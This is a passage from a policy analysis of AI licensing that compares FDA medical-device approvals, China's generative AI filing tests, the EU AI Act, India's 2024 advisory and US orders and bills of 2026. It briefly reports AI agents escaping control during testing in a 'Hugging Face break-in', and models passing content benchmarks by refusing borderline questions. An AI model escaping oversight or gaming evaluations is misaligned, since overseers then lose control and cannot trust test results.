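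### Does licensing delay benefits and protect large companies?

*An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* points out that a drug typically takes 10 to 15 years to get from discovery to registration, while AI models are often released and replaced in 10 to 15 months. The comparison exaggerates the problem, because most of those years are spent on discovering and testing the drug, not on the FDA's review.

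But even a short review takes up much of an AI model's commercial life. Two months is about 1% of a drug's 12 years on the market under patent, but a third of the time for a model that its maker replaces after six months. The public loses less than the company does, because people can keep using the previous model while they wait. They miss only the new model's improvements, which may be small for drafting emails but large for finding security flaws before attackers do. The essay suggests giving cybersecurity defenders early access to powerful tools, which a provisional licence could allow.

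Regulators can also save time without obviously lowering safety. Chandra, Kao and colleagues found that the FDA's Breakthrough Therapy Designation, a programme for speeding up promising drugs, shortened clinical development by 23% and had no effect on how safe the drugs later proved to be. Simpler trials seem to explain part of the time saved.

The same essay argues that licensing favours large companies, which can afford lawyers and survive a delay. The evidence from medical devices supports this. Full FDA approval costs an average of $75 million, according to a survey of device firms that Rogers cites. When devices left the strictest class, the firms with the least FDA experience increased their submissions by about 850%, compared with about 50% for the most experienced firms. Stern found that firms short of money were 25 to 52% less common among the first firms to enter a new device market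 than among later entrants.

Carpenter and Ting's model suggests that a regulator may treat small firms unfairly without meaning to. When testing is short, the regulator suspects that a small firm with a weak product stopped early to save money, so it refuses more good products from small firms and approves more bad ones from large firms. When testing is long, the pattern reverses. They found support for the predictions about bad approvals in 25 years of FDA decisions. AI tests are mostly short, so a regulator should be wary of trusting an application just because a famous company sent it.

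Supporters of licensing reply that approval creates trust, which helps little-known companies most. A hospital might buy an unknown firm's licensed cancer detector instead of a large company's product. Grennan and Town's results partly support this, since European doctors used more of a stent as American trials reduced their uncertainty about it. Grennan and Town also estimated that the stent market would shrink significantly without any European testing. These results show the value of good evidence rather than of a regulator's veto, but companies ran the larger trials mainly because the FDA wouldn't let them sell their stents otherwise.

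Brookings' *Regulatory uncertainty is what actually holds back innovation* reports that unpredictable rules discourage investment, especially by smaller firms, even when the rules aren't very burdensome. A strict standard that small firms can read in advance may therefore harm them less than a vague one.

A regulator could also pay part of a small firm's testing costs and still deter bluffing, because deterrence depends on how much the firm itself pays relative to the value of the licence. If a worthless product has a 2% chance of passing, a firm that pays $400,000 for a chance at a licence worth $20 million is as well deterred as one that pays $10 million for a chance at a licence worth $500 million. The test would have to be just as thorough, since a small firm's product can injure people as badly as a large firm's.

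## What have existing approval regimes for AI achieved?

The FDA has authorised more than 1,600 medical devices that contain AI, and China's internet regulator has allowed more than 1,200 generative AI services to launch publicly after a safety assessment. Officials can therefore process AI products in large numbers, but there is little evidence on whether this makes the products safer. The EU's rules for high-risk AI are broader, but the first of them won't apply until December 2027. India told companies in March 2024 to get government permission for untested models, then dropped the requirement two weeks later.

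| Regime | What triggers it | Evidence demanded | Who judges the evidence | Products passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US medical devices | The maker intends the product to diagnose, treat or prevent disease | Usually, that the product is equivalent to one already on sale | The FDA | 1,614 on its list by September 2026 |
| Chinese generative AI | A public service could shape opinion or mobilise people | A safety assessment, with set pass marks | The provider, then the internet regulator | 1,245 by October 2026 |
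| EU AI Act | The system has a listed high-risk use or is part of certain regulated products | A technical file showing that it meets the Act's requirements | Usually the maker, sometimes an outside body | None, as the duties don't apply yet |
| India's advisory | The model is "under-tested" or unreliable | None specified | The IT ministry | None known |

### How AI medical devices reach the American market

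Most AI devices go through the 510(k) route, which relies on substantial equivalence to a device already on sale (the predicate) and usually requires no testing on patients. If nothing similar is on sale and the risk is low or moderate, the maker can take the De Novo route, which requires showing that the device itself is safe and effective. Later devices can then use that device as their predicate. The riskiest devices go through full premarket approval.

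*Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* (Windecker, Baj and colleagues, 2025) studied the 903 AI devices on the FDA's list in August 2024. Of these, 877 had come through 510(k), 22 through De Novo and only two through premarket approval, and the other two were exempt from 510(k). The proportions had hardly changed when the list reached 1,247 devices, 96% of which had come through 510(k), according to FDA Law Blog's *FDA’s Latest Lists for Digital Health Technologies*.

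By September 2026 the FDA's list of AI devices had 1,614 entries, none of which used generative AI, according to The Medical Futurist's *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices*. The true number of AI devices is probably higher, since IntuitionLabs notes that the FDA finds them by searching its public summaries for AI terms and calls the list "not a comprehensive resource."

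The weakness of the 510(k) route is that equivalence can pass down a long chain. Suppose a maker has a program that marks lung nodules and tests it against a panel of radiologists. A second maker shows that its program is equivalent to the first, and a third compares its program with the second. Each comparison may be reasonable, although nobody has tried the third program on a patient. Windecker and colleagues point out that the FDA's rules don't stop a maker from using a voluntarily recalled device as a predicate, so the chain can include a failed product. All six implanted AI devices in their study came through 510(k), and makers later recalled two of them.

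### Few devices had prospective tests

In a prospective study, researchers recruit patients and then follow what happens when clinicians use the device. A retrospective study runs the device on stored records, which is cheaper but can't show how clinicians respond to it. The FDA's public summaries mentioned a clinical study for 505 of the 903 devices. Windecker and colleagues could identify 41 of these studies as prospective but not randomised and another 12 as randomised trials, which together cover 53 devices, or about 6% of the 903. The real figure could be higher, since the summaries didn't give the design of 259 studies.

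*1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues, 2026) applied a stricter test to all the devices authorised by December 2025. It searched for trials on the US government's public register, using the links in the FDA's summaries, and found them for 34 devices. It describes these trials as prospective, although its table classes four as retrospective. Three of the 34 had a main outcome that directly affects patients, such as death, serious illness or quality of life. Most of the others measured accuracy. A quarter of the trials had fewer than 100 participants, and only nine reported results for subgroups such as women or older people.

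The figure of three makes the evidence look a little worse than it is. A trial that began after clearance, perhaps in another country, wouldn't appear in the FDA's summary. Many devices also don't need a trial that measures deaths. If a program only measures the volume of the heart on a scan, a comparison with careful manual measurements may be enough. Companies may also have given the FDA evidence that isn't public, though a hospital choosing between two cancer detectors can't see that evidence either.

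Once a device has clearance, its maker has little reason to run a trial. Abulibdeh and colleagues report that American insurers will cover cleared devices whether or not anyone has shown that patients benefit, and that investors in start-ups care more about clearance than about outcomes. Insurers act as a second check on the regulator for drugs, but they seem to do so much less for AI devices.

### The recall studies

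*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) matched 950 AI devices to the FDA's recall records in November 2024. Makers had recalled 60 of them (6.3%). The study counted 182 recall events, one for each pairing of a recall with a device. Diagnostic or measurement errors accounted for 109 events. By the end of the study, 108 events remained unresolved, 20 of them after more than three years.

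Of the 182 recall events, 79 (43.4%) came within a year of clearance, about double the rate for all 510(k) devices. About 97% of the AI devices had no recall in their first year, and about 92% had none in their first five. The early share of recalls is probably high partly because so many of the devices were new. A device cleared in 2023 couldn't yet have had a recall in its fifth year.

Lee and colleagues found that the odds of a recall were 2.8 times as high for devices without reported clinical validation. They suggest requiring prospective tests, or granting clearances that lapse unless the maker supplies confirming data.

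A later study makes the link between clinical evidence and recalls look less certain. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, re-examined the 903 devices from Windecker's study. Makers had recalled 43 of them. The recall rate was 2.6% for devices with a clinical study and 7.8% for those without one. But the rate also varied by product type, at 12.1% for AI built into equipment and 2.1% for software alone. After adjusting for such differences, Ren and colleagues estimated that a typical device had a 3.7% chance of a recall in its first year with a clinical study and a 4.9% chance without one. The uncertainty ranges overlap almost completely, so the study can't rule out that clinical evidence made no difference.

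The same study found that European safety notices were a useful warning sign for American devices. Ren and colleagues collected notices that makers had issued in 18 European countries and looked for the American devices in them. Makers had recalled 7 of the 25 devices that appeared only in the European notices, compared with 22 of the 826 that appeared in neither those notices nor the FDA's database of problem reports. The numbers are small, but an American regulator could check foreign notices at almost no cost.

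Recalls are a poor measure of harm. A maker may fix a fault with a software update and never call it a recall, and a fault that nobody notices leads to no recall. Publicly traded companies made 53% of the devices in Lee's study but had 92% of the recalls. Lee and colleagues suspect that investors push these companies to launch too early. Or their products may have more users, which would make faults more likely to be found.

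### Medical AI outside the system

Some of the most widely used medical AI has never gone through FDA review. Abulibdeh and colleagues cite the records company Epic's model for predicting sepsis, which more than half of American hospitals had deployed. It missed 67% of the patients with sepsis and raised alerts for 18% of all hospital patients. They rightly attribute this to weak validation, but the FDA hadn't authorised the model, so its failure is evidence about what the regime leaves out, not about the 510(k) standard.

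Hospitals also build their own models. Scott Gottlieb, a former head of the FDA, argued in 2026 that Congress should write separate rules for models that academic medical centres develop and use, rather than regulate them as commercial devices or leave them unregulated. Three experts supported the plan in RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models*. It makes some sense, because a hospital can follow its own patients and switch the model off, which an outside company often can't do. But a second hospital that copies the model has different patients and equipment, so the lighter rules should probably apply only to the hospital that built it.

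In August 2026 the American Medical Association (AMA) proposed a plan for FDA oversight of generative AI, with rules that depend on risk. In October it added a framework under which AI agents would gain clinical authority only on the basis of evidence (Bruce, *AMA: Agentic AI must earn clinical authority through evidence*, 2026). The framework is similar to Britain's proposed learner stage and would also cover systems like Doctronic's in Utah.

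### China's assessment and filing system

Since August 2023, China has required some generative AI services to pass a security assessment and file with the authorities before they open to the public. *Boiling the Frog* (2026), a study of AI agents that also reviews the law, traces this duty to Article 17 of the country's Interim Measures. Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* explains that the duty applies to services that can influence public opinion or mobilise people. Any popular chatbot might meet this description, and Xinhua's *346 generative AI services filed with Cyberspace Administration of China* (2025) reports that DeepSeek and Baidu's Ernie Bot have filed.

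A service that must complete "filing" before release is in much the same position as one that needs a licence. The provider files the service with the provincial office of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) and files its algorithm separately with the central office, according to Yin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Cybersecurity 2026*. A company that only connects its product to an already filed model only has to register the product with the local office and show users the model's name and number. This resembles the split between model and product that the Ada Lovelace Institute proposed, except that the requirements for the product are much lighter.

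The number of filed services has grown quickly:

| Date | Services filed in total |
|---|---|
| December 2023 | 64 |
| December 2024 | 302 |
| December 2025 | 748 |
| October 2026 | 1,245 |

The first two totals are from Cui (2025) and the third is from MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). The latest is from the Cyberspace Administration of China's notice *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), which also gives the number of registered products (955) but not the number of services that applied and failed.

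### What the Chinese tests measure

The assessment has had a national standard since November 2025, State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025). It is much more specific than anything the FDA or the EU has published for AI. The main tests of a model's answers are as follows:

| Test | Minimum questions in the bank | Minimum drawn for the test | Pass mark |
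|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful content | 2,000 | 1,000 | At least 90% of answers contain none of 31 listed risks |
| Questions the model should refuse | 500 | 300 | It refuses at least 95% |
| Questions the model should answer | 500 | 300 | It refuses at most 5% |

Testers run the first test twice, once with people judging the answers and once with software, and the model has to reach 90% both times. They judge the model's answers before any outside filter removes the bad ones. The provider has to update the question banks at least once a month. It also has people check at least 4,000 items of each type of training data, such as text or images, and at least 96% must be free of illegal or "unhealthy" information.

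The standard has fixed pass marks, which Utah's pilot lacks. The third test is also well designed, because without it a model could pass the first two by refusing almost everything.

Much of the standard concerns what a model says about politics and society. Eight of the 31 risks are violations of "socialist core values". They include inciting people to subvert the state, harming the national image and encouraging separatism, but also promoting terrorism, violence and pornography. Nine more risks concern discrimination, and five concern commercial violations such as breach of copyright. Seven concern the rights of other people, one of which is danger to someone's physical or mental health. The last two cover inaccurate or unhelpful answers in sensitive services such as medical information.

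The question bank prioritizes political and discriminatory content, with at least 50 questions required for each kind but only 20 for dangers to health. If a bank of 2,000 has 20 health questions, a random draw of 1,000 will contain about ten. The pass mark allows 100 bad answers, so a model could give a dangerous answer to every health question and still pass. A model that did equally badly on subversion could also pass the first test, but it would probably fail the second, which covers only the political and discrimination categories.

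The standard also doesn't require providers to test whether a model can break into computers or help a novice make a pathogen. A question about explosives might fall under the terrorism category, and providers must check the model for hidden backdoors and monitor attacks on it. But a provider could meet the standard without learning that its model was as good at writing exploits as Zhipu's latest model. The regime is therefore weak evidence about how a licence aimed at physical harm would work, though it shows that a government can make hundreds of companies run a common set of tests.

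How well the tests work is uncertain even for content. *Benchmarking LLM Compliance with China AI Generated Content Regulations* (2026) found that some models scored well on Chinese content rules because they refused ambiguous or borderline questions. The 5% limit on refusals should prevent this, but a provider that writes its own question bank can fill it with easy cases. In an older outside test, *CHiSafetyBench* (2024), even the best model refused only about 70% of the risky questions. This result shows how much reaching a 95% pass mark depends on who chooses the questions. It doesn't show that today's services would fail, because models have changed a lot since then and the questions weren't the official ones.

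The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, an American research group that translated the standard, doubts that the authorities can enforce its stricter parts, because Chinese companies compete fiercely and update their models quickly. The standard calls for only an in-house reassessment after an important update. Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei and DeepSeek helped draft it. Their help probably made the tests more practical, but it also let them influence a standard that their own products have to meet. China is now developing a mandatory standard for AI agents, according to *Boiling the Frog*, which may shift the tests from the text that systems produce towards the actions they take.

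### Conformity assessment in the EU

For most of the high-risk uses that the EU's AI Act lists, including hiring and credit scoring, the maker carries out the conformity assessment itself:

1. It checks that its quality management system, meaning its procedures for design, testing and fixing faults, meets the Act's requirements.
2. It compares the system's technical file with the Act's rules on risk management, data, record-keeping, information for users, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.
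3. It checks that the way it designed the system, and the way it plans to monitor it after release, match the file.
4. It signs a declaration of conformity, adds the CE mark and registers the system in an EU database.

The procedure has some value because the authorities can demand the file later and a false declaration is illegal. But it relies mainly on self-declaration rather than prior approval.

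Biometric systems, such as face recognition, have stricter rules. The maker may assess its own system only if it has fully applied the EU's harmonised standards, technical standards recognised by the European Commission. Otherwise, a notified body, an independent organisation authorised by a member state, must assess the system. The notified body audits the maker's procedures, examines the technical file and can run its own tests. Its certificate for a listed use lasts at most four years. When AI is part of a product that already has its own safety law, such as a lift, the maker follows that law's procedure, which often involves a notified body too.

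The harmonised standards also matter for self-assessment, because the Act is vague. For example, it requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy but doesn't define what is appropriate for software that ranks job applicants. A maker that follows the standards can presume that its system complies. Without them, it has to interpret the law itself and judge its system against that interpretation.

The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC were supposed to finish their AI standards by April 2025, but the first draft, on quality management, did not go out for public comment until that October. Mainly because of this delay, the EU postponed the high-risk duties for listed uses from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The amendment came into force on 27 July 2026, as The National Law Review reported, less than a week before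 the first of these duties would have applied.

The EU regime therefore has no results yet. The delay may also have a lasting effect, because the Act as adopted in 2024 mostly exempts systems already on the market when the duties begin, unless their design changes significantly. If that exemption stays, a company can avoid an assessment by releasing its hiring software in November 2027 and making no significant design changes afterward.

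Europe's older rules for medical devices cover medical AI and already involve notified bodies. But Windecker and colleagues note that Europe has no public list of AI devices like the FDA's, so researchers can't easily count how many devices passed or find out what evidence supported them.

### India's two-week permission rule

On 1 March 2024 India's Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology told online platforms to get the government's "explicit permission" before offering "under-tested" or unreliable AI models to Indian users, and to label such models. The advisory followed a row over Google's chatbot Gemini, according to JSA's *MeitY's advisory on deployment of AI models*. The government had objected to Gemini's answer about whether Prime Minister Narendra Modi was a fascist.

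The ministry didn't specify a test for models to pass. IAPP's *India's foray into regulating AI* points out that it also left important terms undefined, including "untested". A company that considered its model well tested could conclude that it didn't need permission, while a cautious company might have applied for every product. Start-up founders protested, and Aravind Srinivas, who runs the AI search company Perplexity, called the advisory a "bad move by India", according to IPRMENTLAW.

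On 15 March the ministry issued a new advisory that dropped the permission requirement, presumably because of the industry's concerns, as AZB & Partners' *MeitY Revises AI Advisory, Does Away with Government Permission Requirement* (2024) suggests. Platforms still had to label unreliable models. Nachiappan, in *India's Nimble AI Approach* (2024), sees the reversal as a sign of the government's agility. It was certainly better than keeping a rule that nobody could apply, but the ministry could have found the rule's problems by consulting companies for two weeks before publishing it.

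India had not prepared a definition, a test or an office to process applications. The episode is better evidence that a permission rule needs all three than that licensing AI is impractical, though it is sometimes used to argue the latter.

### Speed, rigour and evasion

Approval can be fast when applicants know what to submit. The FDA aims to decide on a 510(k) application within 90 days, not counting time spent waiting for the company. China completed about 50 filings a month in the first ten months of 2026, up from 37 a month in 2025. But reviews in both countries are fast partly because the evidence is modest. The EU's delay comes mostly from lawmakers setting a deadline for companies before anyone had written the standards, rather than from reviews.

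None of the four regimes is nearly as strict as the FDA's regime for new drugs. The FDA can demand more evidence for devices, as it did for the heart stents that Grennan and Town studied. The evidence for AI devices is much thinner, mainly because most of them enter the market through a route designed for small variations on familiar products. A licensing law for AI could easily repeat this problem. If it let applicants rely on similarity to an earlier model, most would do so and avoid the strict route.

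Companies have legal ways around each regime. In the United States, a company can sell a general-purpose chatbot that millions of people ask about their symptoms, as long as it doesn't market the chatbot as a medical device. China's rules cover services for the public in mainland China, so a company can use a model internally or publish its weights abroad without passing the tests. In the EU, the maker decides whether its own system qualifies for the exemption for narrow tasks. No one knows how often companies use these routes to avoid scrutiny, because a product that stays outside a regime doesn't appear in its records.

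The missing records also make it impossible to say how much harm the regimes have prevented. The FDA's list and China's notices show what passed, but not what companies withdrew, redesigned or never submitted because they expected to fail. A regime that deterred every dangerous product would have much the same public record as one that had no dangerous products to stop.

None of the four has a control group, meaning similar products sold at the same time without the requirement. The recall studies compare authorised devices with each other, so they can help show which devices fail but not what would have happened without the FDA. A 6% recall rate might be low for such new technology, or it might be low because few hospitals check. Comparing countries doesn't help much either, since the FDA reviews cancer detectors and China reviews chatbots. The growing totals don't show that approval is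 harmless to innovation, because nobody knows how many products companies would have released without it.

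## How close is the United States to licensing AI models?

No US law requires a company to get approval before it releases an AI model. But in the summer of 2026 the federal government caused one company to take its newest models off the market, and reportedly asked another to delay a release. One bill in Congress would require approval, and several others would let the government stop a dangerous model without having to approve the rest. None of them seems close to a vote.

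Licensing had more support in the industry three years earlier. In May 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, proposed to a Senate subcommittee an agency that would license AI work above a certain level of capability and could revoke licences. That September two senators, the Democrat Richard Blumenthal and the Republican Josh Hawley, published a framework for licensing. An independent body would license companies that develop advanced general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, or models for high-risk uses, such as face recognition. To hold a licence, a company would need programmes for managing risk, testing before release, governing its data and reporting incidents. This is closer to licensing the developer than to approving each model, since a company with good programmes could presumably release its next model without separate approval.

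Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, supported licensing. But by May 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was telling senators that requiring government approval before a release would be "disastrous."

### The order of June 2026

The Trump administration has also rejected licensing, at least on paper. On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). The White House had abruptly postponed a nearly identical draft in late May, after inviting AI executives to the signing, according to *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026).

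The order tells several agencies to set up the following process within 60 days:

1. The agencies develop classified tests of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks, and decide what result makes a model a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) makes that determination after consulting other officials.
2. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is working on is covered.
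3. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners.
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together, so that organisations such as power companies can use the model to find their own weaknesses early.

The 30 days come before the release to partners, so the public may have to wait longer. The May draft allowed up to 90 days, which some industry officials wanted to cut to 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

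Every step is voluntary for the developer. The lawyers Levi, Ridgway and colleagues point out in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* that a company that stays out faces no penalty but may find it harder to win government contracts or become a trusted partner. Under Section 3(c), nothing in the section authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new AI models.

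This denial covers only what that section authorises, and another clause preserves every power that agencies already have under other laws. The order also doesn't specify what officials should do if a test shows that a model is dangerous. In a statement carried by Capitol Releases, Don Beyer, a Democratic congressman, complained that the order "fails to define procedures for responding" to the risks that tests reveal. The administration soon needed such a procedure and had to improvise one.

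### How Fable and Mythos left the market

Soon after the order, Anthropic decided to expand access to its newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which controls exports of sensitive technology, then directed the company to suspend access for every foreign national. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, says another company had apparently warned the bureau that foreign adversaries could bypass the models' restrictions on finding software vulnerabilities. The center also notes that the classified tests could not have been ready by then.

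The directive also covered foreign nationals living in the United States, because American export law can treat giving them technology as an export. An online service doesn't normally know its users' nationalities, and a business customer may have thousands of employees. Anthropic concluded that it could comply only by shutting down the models for everyone.

The models were unavailable for weeks. Anthropic negotiated privately with the White House until the administration lifted the controls, and Fable returned with tighter guardrails that pass more requests to weaker models. OpenAI meanwhile delayed the release of GPT-5.6, reportedly because the White House had asked it to. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, describes both cases in an essay and calls the result a "licensing system in disguise."

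The government's worry about Fable may well have been justified. A model that finds flaws in software is dangerous if attackers can easily remove its restrictions, and the new guardrails suggest there was something to fix. But outsiders can't check whether the worry was justified. Anthropic says officials had tested the model with the company and assured it that the model was safe. When the government imposed the controls, it gave its evidence only verbally, without a report from experts, and the public learned the reason from the press.

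### Is it a licensing system?

The administration can point out that no developer has to submit anything, and it can cite section 3(c), while critics look at what happened to the models. Adam Conner also uses the phrase "de facto" licensing in the title of his Lawfare article. Conner (2026) explains in *The Many Open Questions* that the administration had still not published its testing framework by October, so outsiders didn't know which models it covered or whether a developer could share a covered model with other governments.

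Carpenter and Ezell define approval regulation as required tests combined with a veto. The administration had something close to a veto that summer, because it could use export controls to make a model too difficult to sell, but it required no tests and had no approval to give. The lack of approval matters most to companies, because a company with a licence knows that it may sell its product until the regulator takes formal steps to withdraw the licence. Companies therefore bore much of the burden of licensing without that security. Anthropic had assurances, by its own account, but still lost its market.

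The Cato Institute goes somewhat beyond its evidence when it argues that companies that refuse the voluntary tests will probably face retaliation. Anthropic had cooperated with the tests, so what happened to it is little evidence of how the government would treat a company that refused. It does show that the system was unpredictable, which is a problem in itself.

Cato's essay is more persuasive on procedure, partly because the institute also dislikes formal licensing, calling FDA-style approval "deeply flawed" for a technology that moves so fast. But it considers the informal version worse in some ways, because a licensing agency has to work within limits set by Congress, decide on technical grounds and give reasons that a company can challenge.

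### The September accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump and AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for AI in general.) The White House's Super Intelligence Force, led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, began work in October. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that at its first meeting the group commissioned a report on the cybersecurity, biology and control risks of AI models, and assigned an official to set up incident reporting.

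In December the group set its first deadlines. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later. This order is a little awkward because the companies have to choose their auditors before they know the standards.

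An audit under the accord is much weaker than a licence, because voluntary commitments can't give anybody the legal power to refuse a release. An auditor who finds a serious fault has to hope that the company fixes it or that the government finds another law to use.

### What the bills would require

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three bills that would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department and give the government power to block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, which he announced on 3 December, would require approval before release. The House sponsors of the SAFE AI Act published a discussion draft on 2 December. The FRONTIER Act dates from July, and Representative Lori Trahan issued a revised version in November. The table adds S. 2938, which Hawley and Blumenthal introduced in 2025, and a draft that Anthropic has been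 circulating in Congress.

| Proposal | Who tests the model | Who can stop a release | If officials do nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | The new regulator, by withholding approval | The model stays off the market |
| SAFE AI Act draft | Government evaluators inside the company | The Commerce Secretary | The company can release a model that meets the standards |
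| Revised FRONTIER Act | Independent organisations | The government, if the model is dangerous | The company can release the model |
| S. 2938 | The Energy Department | Nobody, if the developer takes part in the tests | The company can release the model |
| Anthropic's draft | Independent evaluators, whom the company may pay | A judge, at the government's request | The company can release the model |

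The MONITOR Act differs from the others in the last column, which depends on who has to act first. Hashim and colleagues, who clearly want strong regulation, call the act a "full-on licensing regime" and think it would in effect make the administration's current practice official.

They still consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three. Its evaluators would test models before a company used them internally and before release. This would help only partly in cases like the Hugging Face break-in, because the agents escaped during testing. Still, evaluators inside the company might have acted on the early alert. The draft would also make developers liable when their models take unintended actions that harm others.

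The draft would also give the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department office that tests AI models, a power that goes beyond anything in Salvador's scheme. CAISI could limit how fast a company's models gain capabilities, or how much computing power and other inputs go into them. It could also require meaningful human oversight of the work, and Hashim and colleagues point out that it could use this to ban fully automated AI research. CAISI could therefore control how quickly a company develops its next model, which an ordinary licence for a finished product does not do.

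Republican Celeste Maloy, one of the draft's sponsors, describes its aim more modestly, as asking companies to "show they've done their homework" before wide use (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

S. 2938 is milder than the framework that the same two senators published in 2023, because it would have the government collect evidence first and leave licensing for later. The Energy Department would test advanced models with red-team attacks and examine their training data and weights. Developers who don't take part, or don't hand over what the department asks for, would be barred from releasing their models, with fines of at least $1 million a day. The bill doesn't require a particular test result, although Briefly's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market*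 summarises it as requiring models to meet safety criteria before release. According to the bill's text on congress.wiki, the department would have 360 days to recommend a permanent system to Congress, and would have to develop options for dealing with superintelligence that could include nationalisation.

The Ban Superintelligence Act (H.R. 10538) would ban superintelligence rather than license it. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced the bill in early September, according to *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount* (Irwin, 2026). A ban avoids having to set a standard for approval, but someone would still have to test models to find out whether the ban applied to them.

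### The FRONTIER Act licenses the testers

How close the United States is to licensing AI models depends heavily on definitions. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), in the version that Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced in July as H.R. 9925, would have an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security license independent verification organisations. These organisations would assess whether the largest developers were managing catastrophic risks well enough. A developer would count as one of the largest if, over the past three years, it had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI.

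The licence requirement therefore applies to the testers, not the models. A tester could lose its licence if models it had verified turned out to be too dangerous, unless it had spotted the problem and the developer had ignored its advice. This is a sensible incentive to report faults, and it helps offset any wish to please the companies the tester assesses.

The bill defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or destroy more than $1 billion of property, in a single incident. The incident has to involve a model that helps with a weapon, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escapes control. A developer manages the risk acceptably if the model's expected benefits outweigh it.

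The AI Now Institute wants AI regulation to weigh benefits against risks, which requires estimating probabilities. Suppose, using made-up figures, that a model will bring $50 billion of benefits but could cause a disaster costing $10 trillion. The model passes if the chance of disaster is 1 in 1,000, an expected loss of $10 billion, but fails if the chance is 1 in 100, an expected loss of $100 billion. Regulators currently have no test that could determine which probability is right.

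The July text also covers only models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and it lets the Under Secretary raise this threshold but not lower it. The regulator would also need the power to lower it, because training a model to a given level of capability keeps taking fewer operations.

Trahan's revision expanded the bill to cover risks from AI that improves itself, according to *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). The revised bill has no binding federal safety standards, which makes it the least prescriptive of the three December bills. Obernolte has not formally joined it.

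### Anthropic's draft and the burden of proof

Anthropic's draft AI safety bill, which leaked to Politico in October, would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evades its developer's control. Evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would have to report such a risk within 72 hours of completing an assessment. Companies could pay the evaluators as long as the payment didn't depend on the results, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). A federal judge in Washington would then decide whether to stop the model, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would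 let Washington block?* (2026).

The draft's numbers are close to those in the FRONTIER Act, but it puts the burden of proof on the government and requires the danger to be imminent. Suppose tests suggest a 5% chance that a model will help somebody cause a $100 billion disaster in the next two years. The expected loss is $5 billion. A licensing authority could ask for more evidence before allowing a release. Under the draft, a judge might well find that a 5% chance over two years isn't imminent, and the company could then sell the model while the government looked for better evidence.

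Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the draft might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it is now. This seems plausible if the new law replaced tools such as export controls, and less so if it added to them. Anthropic calls the proposals "sensible policies" and says it has promoted them since June. Its models had also just been off the market for weeks based on verbal evidence, so the company had an obvious reason to want a judge involved.

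### Deadlines, silence and appeals

A licensing law has to specify what happens if the regulator misses its deadline. A company can start human trials of a drug if the FDA doesn't object in time, but it can't sell the drug without the FDA's approval. Approving AI models by default would be reckless if the regulator had too few staff to finish its reviews, but if models were refused by default, officials could block one indefinitely without having to defend the decision.

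The access periods proposed so far are short. The June order allows 30 days, and a bill for an AI Safety Board, which opponents blocked, would have allowed 45. Neither period is a deadline for a decision. A deadline would matter much more under the MONITOR Act's approval rule, because the model would have to wait for approval. One reasonable compromise is a fixed deadline that the regulator can extend once if it explains in writing what evidence is missing.

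Appeals are also slower than AI development. A company can usually challenge a federal agency's decision in court, where judges ask whether the agency followed the law and had a rational basis. If the company wins, the judges normally send the case back for a new decision. This can easily take a year, by which time the company will probably have replaced the model. A useful right of appeal would therefore need its own deadline, perhaps a few weeks.

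### Where the bills stand

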